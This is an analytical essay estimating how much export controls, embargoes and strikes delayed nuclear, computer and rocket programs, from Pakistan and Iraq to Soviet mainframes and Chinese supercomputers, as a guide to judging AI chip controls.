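Pakistan's industry was too weak to develop centrifuges without extensive foreign assistance, according to Albright and Hinderstein (2006), in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*. This is hard to reconcile with Kemp's conclusion that nearly any state could build a basic centrifuge alone. The most likely explanation is that Khan was copying more advanced machines than Kemp had in mind, and needed foreign parts to do it. The controls had made Pakistan very good at smuggling, but its program still depended on foreign spare parts, special materials and instruments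 in 2006, some thirty years after Khan came home.

### Khan's customers

By the late 1980s Khan was selling nuclear technology as well as buying it. Lin's *The AQ Khan Revelations and Subsequent Changes to Pakistani Export Controls* describes how the black-market channels he had set up to bring the technology into Pakistan gradually began to carry it out. His first major customer was Iran, in 1987. Iraq received an offer of bomb designs and centrifuge help in October 1990. Its officials suspected a trap and asked for a sample, but the Gulf War began before they got one.

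Libya placed the largest order, for 10,000 of the P2 centrifuges that Pakistan had adopted as its second model. Each had roughly 100 different components, so the order required about a million parts, which Khan's associates contracted out to workshops in Malaysia, Turkey, South Africa and elsewhere. The finished plant could have enriched enough uranium for about ten bombs a year. Albright and Hinderstein write in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* that Libya could have assembled it in four or five years if Western governments had not exposed the network. British and American intelligence agencies had a shipment of parts seized in October 2003, and Libya gave up its program two months later. By then it had received none of the steel rotors for the P2 order. Rotors are among the hardest parts to make, and a South African company had tried to make them and failed.

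In the same article, Albright and Hinderstein judge it unlikely that Iran could have learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges without the network. If they are right, Western controls on Pakistan had a large drawback that does not appear in Pakistan's own history. An estimate of how much time those controls bought should therefore subtract the years that Khan's customers saved from the years that Pakistan lost.

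Braun and Chyba (2004), in *Proliferation Rings*, feared that such trade would eventually make export controls irrelevant. Pakistan apparently got missile technology from North Korea in exchange for centrifuge technology, so each country got something Western suppliers would have refused it. Blackford (2005), in *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network*, was less pessimistic. He noted that the traditional suppliers had not exported a complete enrichment or reprocessing plant since the 1970s, and that Iran and Libya might not have needed Khan if they could have bought one openly. But he conceded that controls might not slow a program long enough for inspectors to catch it. Iran and Libya both nearly acquired large enrichment plants while under international inspection.

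### Argentina's hidden plant

In 1978 the US Congress barred exports of reactor fuel to countries that did not open all their nuclear plants to inspectors. Argentina refused and lost its supply of American enriched uranium for its research reactors. That year its military government secretly began to build an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. The plant used gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through porous barriers and is an older method than the centrifuge. The government announced the plant in November 1983, a few weeks before handing power to an elected president, surprising the US government.

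Carlos Castro Madero, who ran Argentina's atomic energy commission, said the American cutoff had made the plant necessary, though he had an obvious interest in blaming Washington. Argentina might have built it anyway, since it had wanted an independent nuclear industry for decades and its rival Brazil was also working on enrichment. But the project did begin just as the American fuel supply stopped.

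The plant produced very little enriched uranium, far less than planned. Most historians doubt that the military government ever decided to build a bomb, and Hymans left Argentina off his list of determined programs, so the case can't be used to measure how long restrictions delay a bomb. The American law did delay Argentina's access to enriched fuel, although Argentina got some from other suppliers, including the Soviet Union. The law also seems to have helped push Argentina, which had been buying its fuel openly, to build a secret enrichment plant. Elected governments later ended the danger by agreeing to mutual inspections with Brazil in 1991 and joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995.

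### Iraq after the Osirak raid

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad, usually called Osirak, before it started up. Israel wanted to stop Iraq from making plutonium there. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later said the raid had set Iraq back by as many as fifteen years. The political scientist Dan Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, concludes that the raid caused no substantial delay.

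They disagree partly about how much plutonium the reactor could have made. The CIA estimated about 1 kilogram a year, the Iraqis 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. Even the most sophisticated small bomb needs about 5 kilograms, so on these figures Iraq would have needed between just under eight months and five years to make enough for one. A US congressional estimate put the time at 10 to 30 years.

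To get a bomb from the reactor Israel destroyed, Iraq would also have had to make the plutonium without anyone noticing, and Reiter thinks it would have failed. French technicians were always at the reactor, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, visited regularly. Diverting enough plutonium for a single weapon would have required about 1,200 separate movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. The reactor would also have used extra fuel, which France could have stopped supplying.

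The raid also changed what Saddam Hussein wanted. In September 1981 he brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist who had been in prison since 1979, and told him to build a weapon in secret. Reiter reports that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* describes a tenfold increase in scientists and money. The $10 billion figure looks too high, since Hymans puts the cost of the whole effort at roughly $1 billion, but nobody seems to doubt that the program expanded a great deal.

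Iraq turned from plutonium to enriched uranium and stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors would keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins. The Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their new plants. In August 1981, weeks after the raid, the State Department's intelligence branch called the setback temporary and warned that the attack might have increased Iraq's interest in a bomb, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021).

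In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources to argue that the attack set off a secret weapons program where none had existed, but also forced that program to take a harder and slower technical route. Although the program was grossly inefficient, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon ten years later. A USC Dornsife article quotes her study as describing Iraq's nuclear pursuit before the raid as "both directionless and disorganized".

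Reiter dates the decision earlier, writing that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979. But the source for that order is a memoir by Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist whom a former colleague and two former weapons inspectors accused of exaggerating or misrepresenting his role. Braut-Hegghammer's dating seems safer. If it is right, the raid created the weapons program and deserves little credit for slowing it down.

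Jeremy Tamsett, whose argument Reiter summarizes, gives the best defense of the raid. He attributes Iraq's lack of a bomb by the 1991 Gulf War to the loss of the reactor, which left Iraq with enrichment methods it could not master. Reiter answers that Iraq also had not solved problems it would have faced with plutonium, such as shaping the explosives that compress a bomb's core. He thinks Iraq would probably not have had a weapon by 1991 even with the reactor.

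Estimates of how close Iraq came to a bomb vary less than estimates of the delay. In August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000. Jafar expected enough uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994, and David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimated enough for two by 1995. A 1997 IAEA report gave 1994 as the earliest date for a first bomb. Hymans thinks even this overstated Iraq's progress. In his account, Iraq's scientists took up the work enthusiastically after the raid, but lost their enthusiasm over years of bullying from above.

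Export controls did little to slow Iraq in the 1980s. According to Albright's study of illegal exports, Iraq set out to buy parts for 50 centrifuges, the machine tools to make more, and materials for a few thousand. Suppliers were easy to find. H&H Metalform, a German firm of seven people, had sales of about one million marks in 1984. In 1987 Iraq gave it a contract worth 27.4 million marks for machines to make missile parts, lent it money and took a half share. H&H then introduced Iraqis to German centrifuge experts, and later agreed to supply a machine for making rotors. Another German company let 22 members of the centrifuge program attend a training course, where one of them slipped into a centrifuge hall and copied the layout of the pipes.

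The trade stopped after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and the UN imposed an embargo. The war and the inspections that followed ended the program. Without the raid, Saddam might have gone years without a serious program, in which case the raid brought an Iraqi bomb closer. Or the long war with Iran might have led him to start one anyway, and then losing the reactor might have delayed him by a few years. Barak's fifteen years depends on two conditions, each supported by weak evidence: that Iraq had a determined program in 1981, and that the reactor could have supplied it while French technicians were watching.

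### Iran under export controls and Stuxnet

Iran started its program in the mid-1980s and has since faced nearly every kind of pressure that other governments can apply, starting with export controls. In the 1990s the United States persuaded Russia not to sell Iran a centrifuge plant and China not to sell it a plant for preparing uranium gas. Iran turned to Khan, who sent it 500 centrifuges in the mid-1990s. They were an older model, some cast off by Pakistan, and together could have produced only about a quarter of a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium a year. Iran did not enrich uranium at Natanz, its main plant, until 2006.

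A Russian plant might well have been running years earlier. But Khan's designs let Iran skip many difficult research steps, so the controls gained less time than the refusals alone would suggest, and bad management also explains some of the slowness. A fair estimate is that the controls delayed Iran's ability to make bomb material by several years. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped designing weapons in 2003, and since then nobody has known for certain whether its leaders wanted a finished bomb.

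Stuxnet, a computer worm that reporters have traced to the United States and Israel, then sabotaged centrifuges at Natanz by making them spin at damaging speeds while showing operators normal readings. In late 2009 and early 2010 Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. The New York Times reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials put the setback at 18 months to two years. Outside experts doubted that estimate because the plant's output of enriched uranium kept rising during 2010. The analyst Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that the worm had done little to slow enrichment and might have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses that it then fixed. A delay of some months is easier to defend than one of two years, because outsiders can check the output figures but not the officials' reasoning.

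### The 2015 agreement

In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. It removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and got rid of nearly all its enriched uranium, and inspectors gained much better access. American officials estimated that breakout time rose from two or three months to about a year.

A longer breakout time gives more warning of a bomb but doesn't necessarily delay it. If Iran had been planning to build a bomb in 2030, the agreement might not have changed that date. It gave other governments about nine extra months to notice and respond if Iran started to rush. Those months would have been useless without inspectors to tell them that the rush had begun.

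The agreement worked as intended for about three and a half years. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in mid-2019. By 2023 American officials put breakout time at under two weeks. Iran had kept its engineers and learned to make better centrifuges, so it could regain in a few years what it had given up. But Iran's effort did shrink while the agreement lasted, which did not happen under pressure in any of the other cases.

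Sabotage had the opposite effect. In April 2021 an explosion that Iran blamed on Israel cut the power at Natanz. Within days Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, its highest level yet.

### The strikes of 2025 and the war that followed

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear plants on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. The campaign lasted 12 days. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that it had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, but the Pentagon soon changed the estimate to one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

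Nearly a year and a half later, outsiders still cannot tell which estimate was best. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged every Iranian enrichment plant but one, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared the remaining plant, at Isfahan, to the IAEA on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, the day the bombing started. In November 2026 the agency told its member states that it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

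It has also lost track of Iran's uranium. Before the strikes Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, which Grossi has said could be enough for as many as ten bombs after further enrichment. Reaching 60% takes most of the work needed to turn natural uranium into weapons-grade material. Stephen N R reports in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb while inspectors are kept out?* that there is no verified evidence that Iran has moved toward a bomb since the strikes, but inspectors have not been able to look. The strikes may have delayed a bomb by years if the uranium lies under rubble and Iran has no working centrifuges, but the delay may already be over if Iran has moved the uranium to a small hidden plant.

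War returned in 2026, and without inspections any estimate of its effect would be even more speculative. Iran says it will keep inspectors out of the damaged sites until the war permanently ends. It has told the IAEA that talks on monitoring cannot proceed under military threat, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling".

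*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) notes that a country close to having a bomb may deter its enemies but may also tempt them to attack first. Now that Iran has been attacked, its leaders might give up the capability that provoked the attack or decide they need a finished weapon. In November 2026 Mohammad Javad Larijani, an adviser to the supreme leader, rejected demands that Iran surrender its uranium enriched to 60% and said it might enrich up to 90% for propulsion. His remarks hint that Iran may choose the weapon, but he was not announcing official policy.

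The Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that strikes can stop a program for a while but also drive it underground and give the attackers a false sense of security. Iraq fits that description well, but it is too early to say whether Iran will. The loss of inspections in Iran is already a problem, because governments can plan around a delay only if they have some idea when it will end.

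### Estimates for the six programs

Six hand-picked cases cannot give an average delay. Countries that gave in early are mostly missing, as they are from the sanctions Miller studied, so the link between pressure and increased effort looks more certain than it is. Some of these governments might also have spent more even without pressure, for instance because a neighbor was arming. The delays below are rough judgments, and Iran has several rows because the pressures on it worked in different ways.

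| Program and pressure | Estimated delay | Confidence | Effect on effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, end of American cooperation | 1 to 2 years | Moderate | Rose |
| China, Soviet withdrawal | 0 to 3 years | Low | Rose |
| Pakistan, Western export controls | 0 to 5 years | Low | Rose, and produced a smuggling network that later supplied others |
| Argentina, American fuel cutoff | None measurable, since it probably had no bomb program | Moderate | Probably rose, with a secret enrichment plant |
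| Iraq, Osirak raid | From less than zero to a few years | Low | Rose sharply |
| Iran, export controls | Several years | Low | Continued through Khan's network |
| Iran, Stuxnet | A few months, at most 2 years | Moderate | Little visible change |
| Iran, 2015 agreement | Unknown; breakout time rose to about a year while it held | High for breakout time | Fell until 2019, then rose |
| Iran, June 2025 strikes | A few months to 2 years, by estimates from 2025 | Low | Unknown |
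| Iran, fighting in 2026 | Unknown | None | Unknown |

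## Earlier denials of computers and rocket engines

A country that cannot buy a computer can build a substitute that does the same job, but parity with the best machines of the time is harder to reach and may never come. The difference matters far more for computers than for bombs. If the fastest computers double in speed every two years and a country needs six years to reproduce the one it could not buy, the leaders will have machines eight times as fast as its substitute by the time it is built.

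Governments have withheld several technologies that kept improving in this way. These cases resemble AI chips more closely than the bomb programs do, but their outcomes vary widely. India needed twenty years to replace a rocket engine it had been denied. China had a new world's fastest supercomputer, built with processors it had designed itself, fourteen months after news broke that the US government had cut off its supply of Intel chips.

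### CoCom and Soviet computing

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted computer sales to the Soviet bloc through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. It met in Paris and grew to seventeen members, including most of NATO and Japan. Without a binding treaty, members agreed on lists of goods with military uses, and a government that wanted to sell a listed item asked the others for an exception. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) reports thousands of these exceptions a year during the détente of the 1970s. The Soviet bloc still could not buy the most powerful machines. In 1977 the United States blocked the sale of a $13 million Cyber 76 that the Soviet Union had been trying to buy for three years, according to Time magazine.

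By the mid-1980s the Soviet Union was behind the United States in every kind of general-purpose computer. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compared the dates on which each side first delivered equivalent civilian products, and put the American lead at three to five years in memory chips, four to six in microprocessors and about ten in magnetic disks. The first American commercial supercomputer, the Cray-1, reached a customer in 1976, and the agency did not expect a Soviet one before 1985.

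The Soviet Union kept producing substitute mainframes, the large computers that ran ministries and factories, without getting any closer to parity. Soviet planners copied IBM's System/360 instead of developing their own design, which saved them most of the cost of writing software. Their first copies, the Ryad-1 series, appeared seven to eight years after the originals. IBM had meanwhile brought out the System/370, and the Soviet copies of it were just as late. Soviet engineers improved their machines about as fast as IBM did, so they remained about as far behind as when they started. The CIA estimated that the gap was about four years wider after accounting for how few computers Soviet users could get and how poorly those computers performed for their cost.

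None of these figures measures the effect of the controls. In the best-known attempt to measure it, Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. Soviet industry's own failings also contributed to that lead, so the delay from controls alone could have been anything from a few months to most of the five years. Mountain also had a professional interest in believing that controls worked. Philip Hanson, a British economist who wrote an authoritative study of how the Soviet Union acquired Western technology, was more cautious, concluding in 1981 only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities.

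Even the size of the lead is uncertain. The Pentagon later calculated, using documents from a Soviet insider, that Soviet spying and smuggling had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years by the mid-1980s. The 4–6 year figure agrees with the CIA's for microprocessors, but the 10–12 year figure is hard to reconcile with Mountain's two to five years, unless he had different products in mind. The Pentagon also had a reason to emphasize how much technology was leaking, because it wanted tighter controls at the time.

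### Why stolen technology did not help more

Lind and Mastanduno argue that CoCom was not the main reason the Soviet Union stayed behind, because it obtained much of the technology it wanted. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents worldwide were assigned to steal it. But Soviet industry struggled to produce the technology itself, spread it between factories and improve on it. A manager who tried a new process risked missing his production quota and stood to gain little if it worked. Some managers were reluctant to do anything without instructions. Hanson found that managers at one chemical plant made their British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify using both hands and turning the valve three times counterclockwise.

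A Japanese company sold the Soviet Union a complete plant in Yerevan, Armenia, for making plated-wire memory, along with enough documentation to build copies of the plant. It could produce 120 million bits of memory a year, but in the first eighteen months it produced fewer than eight million, under 5% of capacity. The CIA heard that the low quality of Soviet metals was to blame. The Japanese company stopped making plated-wire memory the same year it handed over the plant.

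Soviet agencies also hindered each other. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes archival evidence that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee would all try to buy the same IBM computer, often outbidding one another.

Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023) point out in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* that the United States loosened the controls in 1969 and tightened them ten years later, and the Soviet Union failed to close the gap in either period. If the controls had been the main cause of the gap, Soviet computing should have gained ground in the 1970s. They add that earlier studies designed to detect an effect found no substantial evidence of one. But comparing the two periods is a weak test, because Washington withheld the best machines even in the looser years, and Soviet factories might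 have needed more than a decade to benefit from easier access.

The controls may also have mattered more than the absorption argument implies. Engineers learn a technology fastest by working with the people who make it, and an embargo prevents that contact far more reliably than it prevents theft. A stolen mainframe came without training courses or a repair service. Cappiello (2010), a history thesis on the 1960s, argues that changes in Western controls led to changes in Soviet policy, and that both sides' policies widened the gap far more than anyone had anticipated. But the Yerevan plant suggests that more contact would not have solved every problem. The controls themselves probably delayed Soviet computing by zero to five years, and the Soviet system probably caused most of the rest of the lag.

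The shortage also affected some users much more than others. The CIA believed that the Soviet Union had enough computers for its most important military projects but that other users would go short. A weapons designer may need only one good machine, which a spy can smuggle in. An AI developer needs many thousands of chips, so under an embargo it would be more like the users who went short. Companies outside the Communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was a hundred to a thousand times smaller. American manufacturers had learned much of what they knew about reliable production from very large production runs, so low output also held back Soviet chipmakers.

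### India's PARAM computer

In the mid-1980s India tried to buy an American Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting. The United States refused to sell the XMP-24 but offered the smaller XMP-14, according to a minister's written answer to India's upper house of parliament, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (Rajya Sabha, 1987). Many accounts, including *Supercomputing in India* (Kuvelkar, 2019), mention only the refusal. The two models used identical processors, but the XMP-24 had two and the XMP-14 had one. India took the smaller machine, which remained under direct American security until 1994, according to *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996).

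India had meanwhile decided to build its own supercomputer. The government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), which started work in August 1988 with almost no experience in the field and about $12 million for three years. According to Patnaik's *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*, it had a 64-processor prototype in roughly two years and delivered the full 256-processor machine, the PARAM 8000, in August 1991. The substitute took three years from the start of the project, or about four from the American decision. The PARAM 8000's theoretical peak was one gigaflops (a billion calculations a second), more than twice that of the XMP-24, but on real problems it reached only a tenth to a fifth of that peak.

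C-DAC could work this fast because it did not have to make processors. Patnaik writes that its engineers developed everything else and "only the chips were imported". The chips were transputers from Inmos, a British company that had designed them to work together in large numbers. When they proved too weak, C-DAC switched in 1992 to a processor from Intel. The United States had withheld a finished machine but let India buy the parts for a different one.

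PARAM did not bring India level with the United States in supercomputing. Intel's Touchstone Delta, which went into service at the California Institute of Technology in 1991, had a peak speed of about 30 gigaflops. C-DAC planned to reach a thousand gigaflops by 1998 but did so around 2003, about six years after the first American machine.

The embargo explains only part of that gap, because it did not last. Cray was selling in India again by 1996, although Washington restricted supercomputer exports again after India's 1998 nuclear tests (Goswami, 2026, *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*). In 2019 the three fastest computers in India were all Crays. The fastest ran at about 3.8 petaflops (a petaflops is a million gigaflops), while the world's fastest machine reached 148.6. India never reached parity, but it could buy what it needed for much of that time, so its experience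 is weak evidence of how long parity would take under a lasting embargo.

### India's cryogenic rocket engine

A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, which gives more push per kilogram of fuel than any other combination in common use. Space agencies use these engines in the upper stages of rockets that lift heavy satellites into high orbits. They are hard to build because the hydrogen has to stay below –253°C until it reaches a combustion chamber at around 3,000°C, and the pumps feeding it spin tens of thousands of times a minute.

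In January 1991 the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) signed a contract with Glavkosmos, the Soviet agency that sold space technology abroad, for rocket engines and the knowledge needed to make them. The United States objected under the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 agreement among supplier countries, and in May 1992 it imposed two-year sanctions on both organizations. Critics found the sanctions odd because a missile that needs a long fueling with liquid hydrogen before launch makes a poor weapon. In July 1993 Russia, which wanted American cooperation in space, agreed to withhold the technology and sell India only finished engine stages.

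ISRO started its own engine project in 1994. The first rocket to carry the Indian engine failed in April 2010. The second put a communications satellite into orbit on January 5, 2014, twenty and a half years after Russia backed out.

The denial caused only part of that delay. ISRO had Russian stages to fly from 2001, which made an Indian engine less urgent. In late 1994 police arrested Nambi Narayanan, who led the cryogenic project, on espionage charges that federal investigators later found to be false, and he has blamed the affair for years of lost progress. Even with Russian teachers, Indian engineers would have needed time to master the design. The denial caused perhaps ten of the twenty years of delay, but that is a guess. It delayed India's first use of such an engine by less, probably around five years, because Russia kept selling finished stages.

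This substitute was useful even though its design was old. The Russian engine that India set out to reproduce came from the Soviet moon program of the 1960s, and the United States had flown a hydrogen-fueled upper stage in 1963. A fifty-year-old engine design can still launch satellites, but a computer from 1963 would have been worthless in 2014. India has since built a larger cryogenic engine but still trails the leaders. In November 2024, ISRO paid SpaceX to launch a 4.7-tonne satellite that was too heavy for India's biggest rocket.

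Goswami sees India's space program as an example of a country turning denial to its advantage, since India now sells cheap launches around the world. This seems to overstate the embargo's role, because most of the foreign satellites that ISRO has launched went up on the PSLV, which has no cryogenic engine.

### China's supercomputers after 2015

In June 2013 Tianhe-2, a Chinese computer built with Intel processors, became the fastest in the world. Its builders, at the National University of Defense Technology, planned to raise its theoretical peak from 55 to about 100 petaflops in 2015 by adding newer Intel chips. The US Commerce Department refused Intel a license to supply them, a decision that became public in April 2015. The department had concluded that Chinese centers were using such machines for work on nuclear weapons.

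In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in the world ranking at 93 petaflops, nearly three times the speed of Tianhe-2. It ran on 40,960 Chinese-designed processors. The ban did not start this project, although some commentators concluded that it had. The ban had come only fourteen months earlier, which is too short a time to design a processor and build a supercomputer around it, and an earlier Sunway machine had already run on Chinese processors in 2011. The ban may have made Chinese officials more willing to pay for such projects.

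Tianhe-2 gives a better measure of the delay, because its builders had announced an upgrade plan and schedule. They designed their own chip to replace the banned Intel ones, and the upgraded machine was ready in late 2017 or early 2018, so the ban delayed the project by two to three years. By the usual measure, China as a whole was not delayed, since it held first place in the supercomputer rankings from June 2013 until an American machine took over in June 2018.

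That measure overstates TaihuLight's capability. The world ranking depends on one test, solving a very large set of linear equations, which suits processors like TaihuLight's that calculate quickly but fetch data from memory slowly. On a newer test closer to ordinary scientific work, TaihuLight scored lower than Japan's K computer, a 2011 machine whose theoretical peak speed is less than a tenth of TaihuLight's.

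Lind and Mastanduno report that the National University of Defense Technology evaded the ban and obtained Intel's Xeon processors for its supercomputers. They quote Gregory Allen, an analyst in Washington, who called the Xeon ban "completely ineffective" at stopping sales through shell companies. The ban was also narrow, applying only to certain Intel chips and a few institutions. Chinese chip designers could still buy foreign software, and Chinese factories could still buy most foreign equipment.

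### What makes a delay long

| Case | Time to a substitute | Parity | What the target could still get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet mainframes | 7 to 8 years after each IBM original | Never | Stolen and smuggled machines, and some legal sales |
| India's PARAM | 3 years from the start of the project | Never, though controls later eased | A smaller Cray, and British and American processors |
| India's cryogenic engine | 20 years | Not yet | Finished Russian stages, without the technology |
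| China's supercomputers | 2 to 3 years for Tianhe-2 | Never lost on the main ranking | Its own processors, foreign chipmaking tools and smuggled Intel chips |

Goswami argues that denial works best when the countries imposing it control the supply chain and cooperate closely, and when the target has little technical capacity and no other suppliers. The four cases here fit that argument fairly well, but they are too few to prove it, and Goswami drew on some of the same history.

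The two short delays came from controls on a product whose parts, or the tools to make them, were still on sale. American rules on computer exports in the 1990s had the same weakness. They covered machines above a certain speed, but buyers could get round them by linking many slower chips, as James Lewis recalls in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank. Chips also improved so quickly that officials had to keep raising the limit. A Stanford study cited by the GAO (1998), the US Congress's audit office, concluded that attempts to control computers below a certain performance would become "increasingly ineffectual". Lewis thinks most such controls failed. He counts designs for parts of military jet engines among the few successes, because the United States protected the know-how as well as the product. India's long wait for a cryogenic engine fits that pattern, because Russia withheld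 the methods of making it and India could not quickly work them out from the finished stages.

A single ally can undo an export ban. In the early 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that CoCom had banned. Soviet shipyards used them to make much quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine had previously turned the Soviet buyers down, but changed its mind when it learned that French firms were selling them similar equipment. India, by contrast, lost its only willing supplier of rocket engine technology in 1993, when that supplier gave in to American pressure, and no other country took its place.

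Lind and Mastanduno expect cooperation against China to be harder than it was against the Soviet Union. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10% of the CoCom countries' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Some of the countries whose help the United States needs also feel less threatened by China than they once did by the Soviet army.

The target country's industrial ability matters most once the technology has leaked or the country could soon develop a substitute. Soviet industry could not make good use of a complete Japanese plant. In 2015, China had experienced processor designers, whose work the government had funded for years before it needed the results. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that China is far better at absorbing foreign technology than the Soviet Union was, citing its success in solar panels, batteries and telecommunications.

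By Goswami's criteria, the present controls on AI chips are among the strongest on the supply side, because so few companies make the essential equipment, but China is among the targets best able to adapt. He expects the controls to constrain China severely for about three to five years. The older cases suggest that China will have usable substitutes within several years but will need much longer to match the best chips, provided that other countries keep withholding the machines that make them.

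Which of these delays matters depends on why a government wants the time. If it wants to keep a rival from a particular dangerous capability, it can count only on the years before the rival has enough good substitutes to reach that capability. A government that wants room to slow down its own developers benefits until the rival reaches parity. For example, if Soviet mainframes had been the dangerous technology, IBM could have paused for several years and still been ahead, or for longer if Soviet progress had depended on copying new IBM machines.

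## Whether being cut off speeds up domestic development

Most estimates from the nuclear, computer and rocket programs put the delay at zero or more. Many critics of chip controls think the delay can be negative, because a country that loses its supplier may build its own version sooner than if it had kept buying. The Osirak raid may have sped up Iraq's pursuit of a bomb in this way. But Iraq hardly had a weapons program before the raid, while China has had a chip industry for decades. Economists have looked for the same effect in ordinary industries, where they can count machines, patents and shipments and compare producers that lost access to foreign goods with those that did not.

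### Why scarcity can lead to invention

In 1932 the economist John Hicks argued that when one input becomes expensive relative to others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. If a ban makes foreign chips scarce, their price rises for anyone who can still get them. An AI company may then pay engineers to write software that needs fewer chips. It may also buy from domestic chipmakers, which can raise money to expand as a result.

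How strongly inventors respond to a shortage depends on how easily buyers can replace the scarce input, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above one, buyers mostly switch to something else. If it is below one, they have no good replacement, so they spend a larger share of their budget on the input even though they get less of it. Any invention that lets them do more with the same amount of the input is then worth a lot of money. The elasticity for AI training compute is probably below one, since extra staff or data cannot make up for a severe lack of processors.

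But a cutoff also deprives engineers of foreign machines to work with and foreign suppliers to learn from, and a company with worse chips may earn less and have less to spend on research. Whether the incentive outweighs these losses is an empirical question.

### What would count as backfiring

A restriction backfires if the target country reaches the capability earlier than it would have with continued access. Higher spending or more patents do not show that this has happened, because the country may work much harder and still reach the capability later.

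Suppose a country needs 60 points of progress before its factories can make a certain AI chip. With open trade, its own engineers add 4 points a year and foreign machines, parts and advice add 6, so it will have the chip in six years. If the supplier cuts it off at the start and the government responds by doubling the domestic budget and staff, its engineers add 8 points a year and nothing comes from abroad. The chip then takes seven and a half years, eighteen months longer than with open trade.

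| Case | Domestic progress per year | Progress from abroad per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade stays open | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Full cutoff, domestic progress doubles | 8 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Full cutoff, domestic progress rises by half | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Half of foreign help gets through, domestic progress doubles | 8 | 3 | About 5.5 |

The restriction backfires only if it adds more to domestic progress than it takes away in foreign help. The third row is more realistic than the second, because doubling a budget rarely doubles progress when the best engineers are already on the project. A leaky restriction can be worse than none. In the last row, the country is alarmed enough to double its effort but still gets half of its foreign help, so it finishes about six months earlier than it would have with no restriction.

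### French cotton under Napoleon's blockade

The best historical evidence that losing access to foreign goods can build a domestic industry comes from France during the Napoleonic Wars, when it tried to shut British goods out of Europe. The blockade kept them out of the north fairly well, but smugglers and merchants found other routes through southern Europe. Some French regions therefore lost much more of their access to British cotton yarn than others, for reasons that had little to do with how good they were at spinning.

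The economic historian Réka Juhász used these differences as a natural experiment in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2018). She compared regions before and after the blockade and found that the better-protected ones increased their capacity in mechanized cotton spinning by more, measured by the number of spindles, the rods on a spinning machine that twist and wind the thread. According to a summary by the American Economic Association (2017), the south had the largest concentration of spindles before the blockade, and the center of the industry was in the north afterwards.

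The effects outlasted the war. Firms in regions that had more spindles after the war were still more productive 30 years later, and French exports of cotton goods rose substantially once peace came, according to the abstract quoted in Equitable Growth's *Evening Must-Read*. Regions with more spinning also had higher industrial output per person until the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later.

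This comes closer to passing the test for backfiring than anything in the nuclear record, because Juhász measured working capacity and had a comparison group. But the comparison was between regions, so if northern mills grew partly by taking business or workers from southern ones, the difference between them exaggerates France's overall gain. Comparing countries helps with this problem. In an earlier draft, Juhász (2014) reported that as late as 1850, France and Belgium, which Napoleon had ruled, had larger cotton spinning industries than continental countries that the blockade had not protected. But French law also kept out most foreign cotton goods for decades after 1815, which may explain part of the later success.

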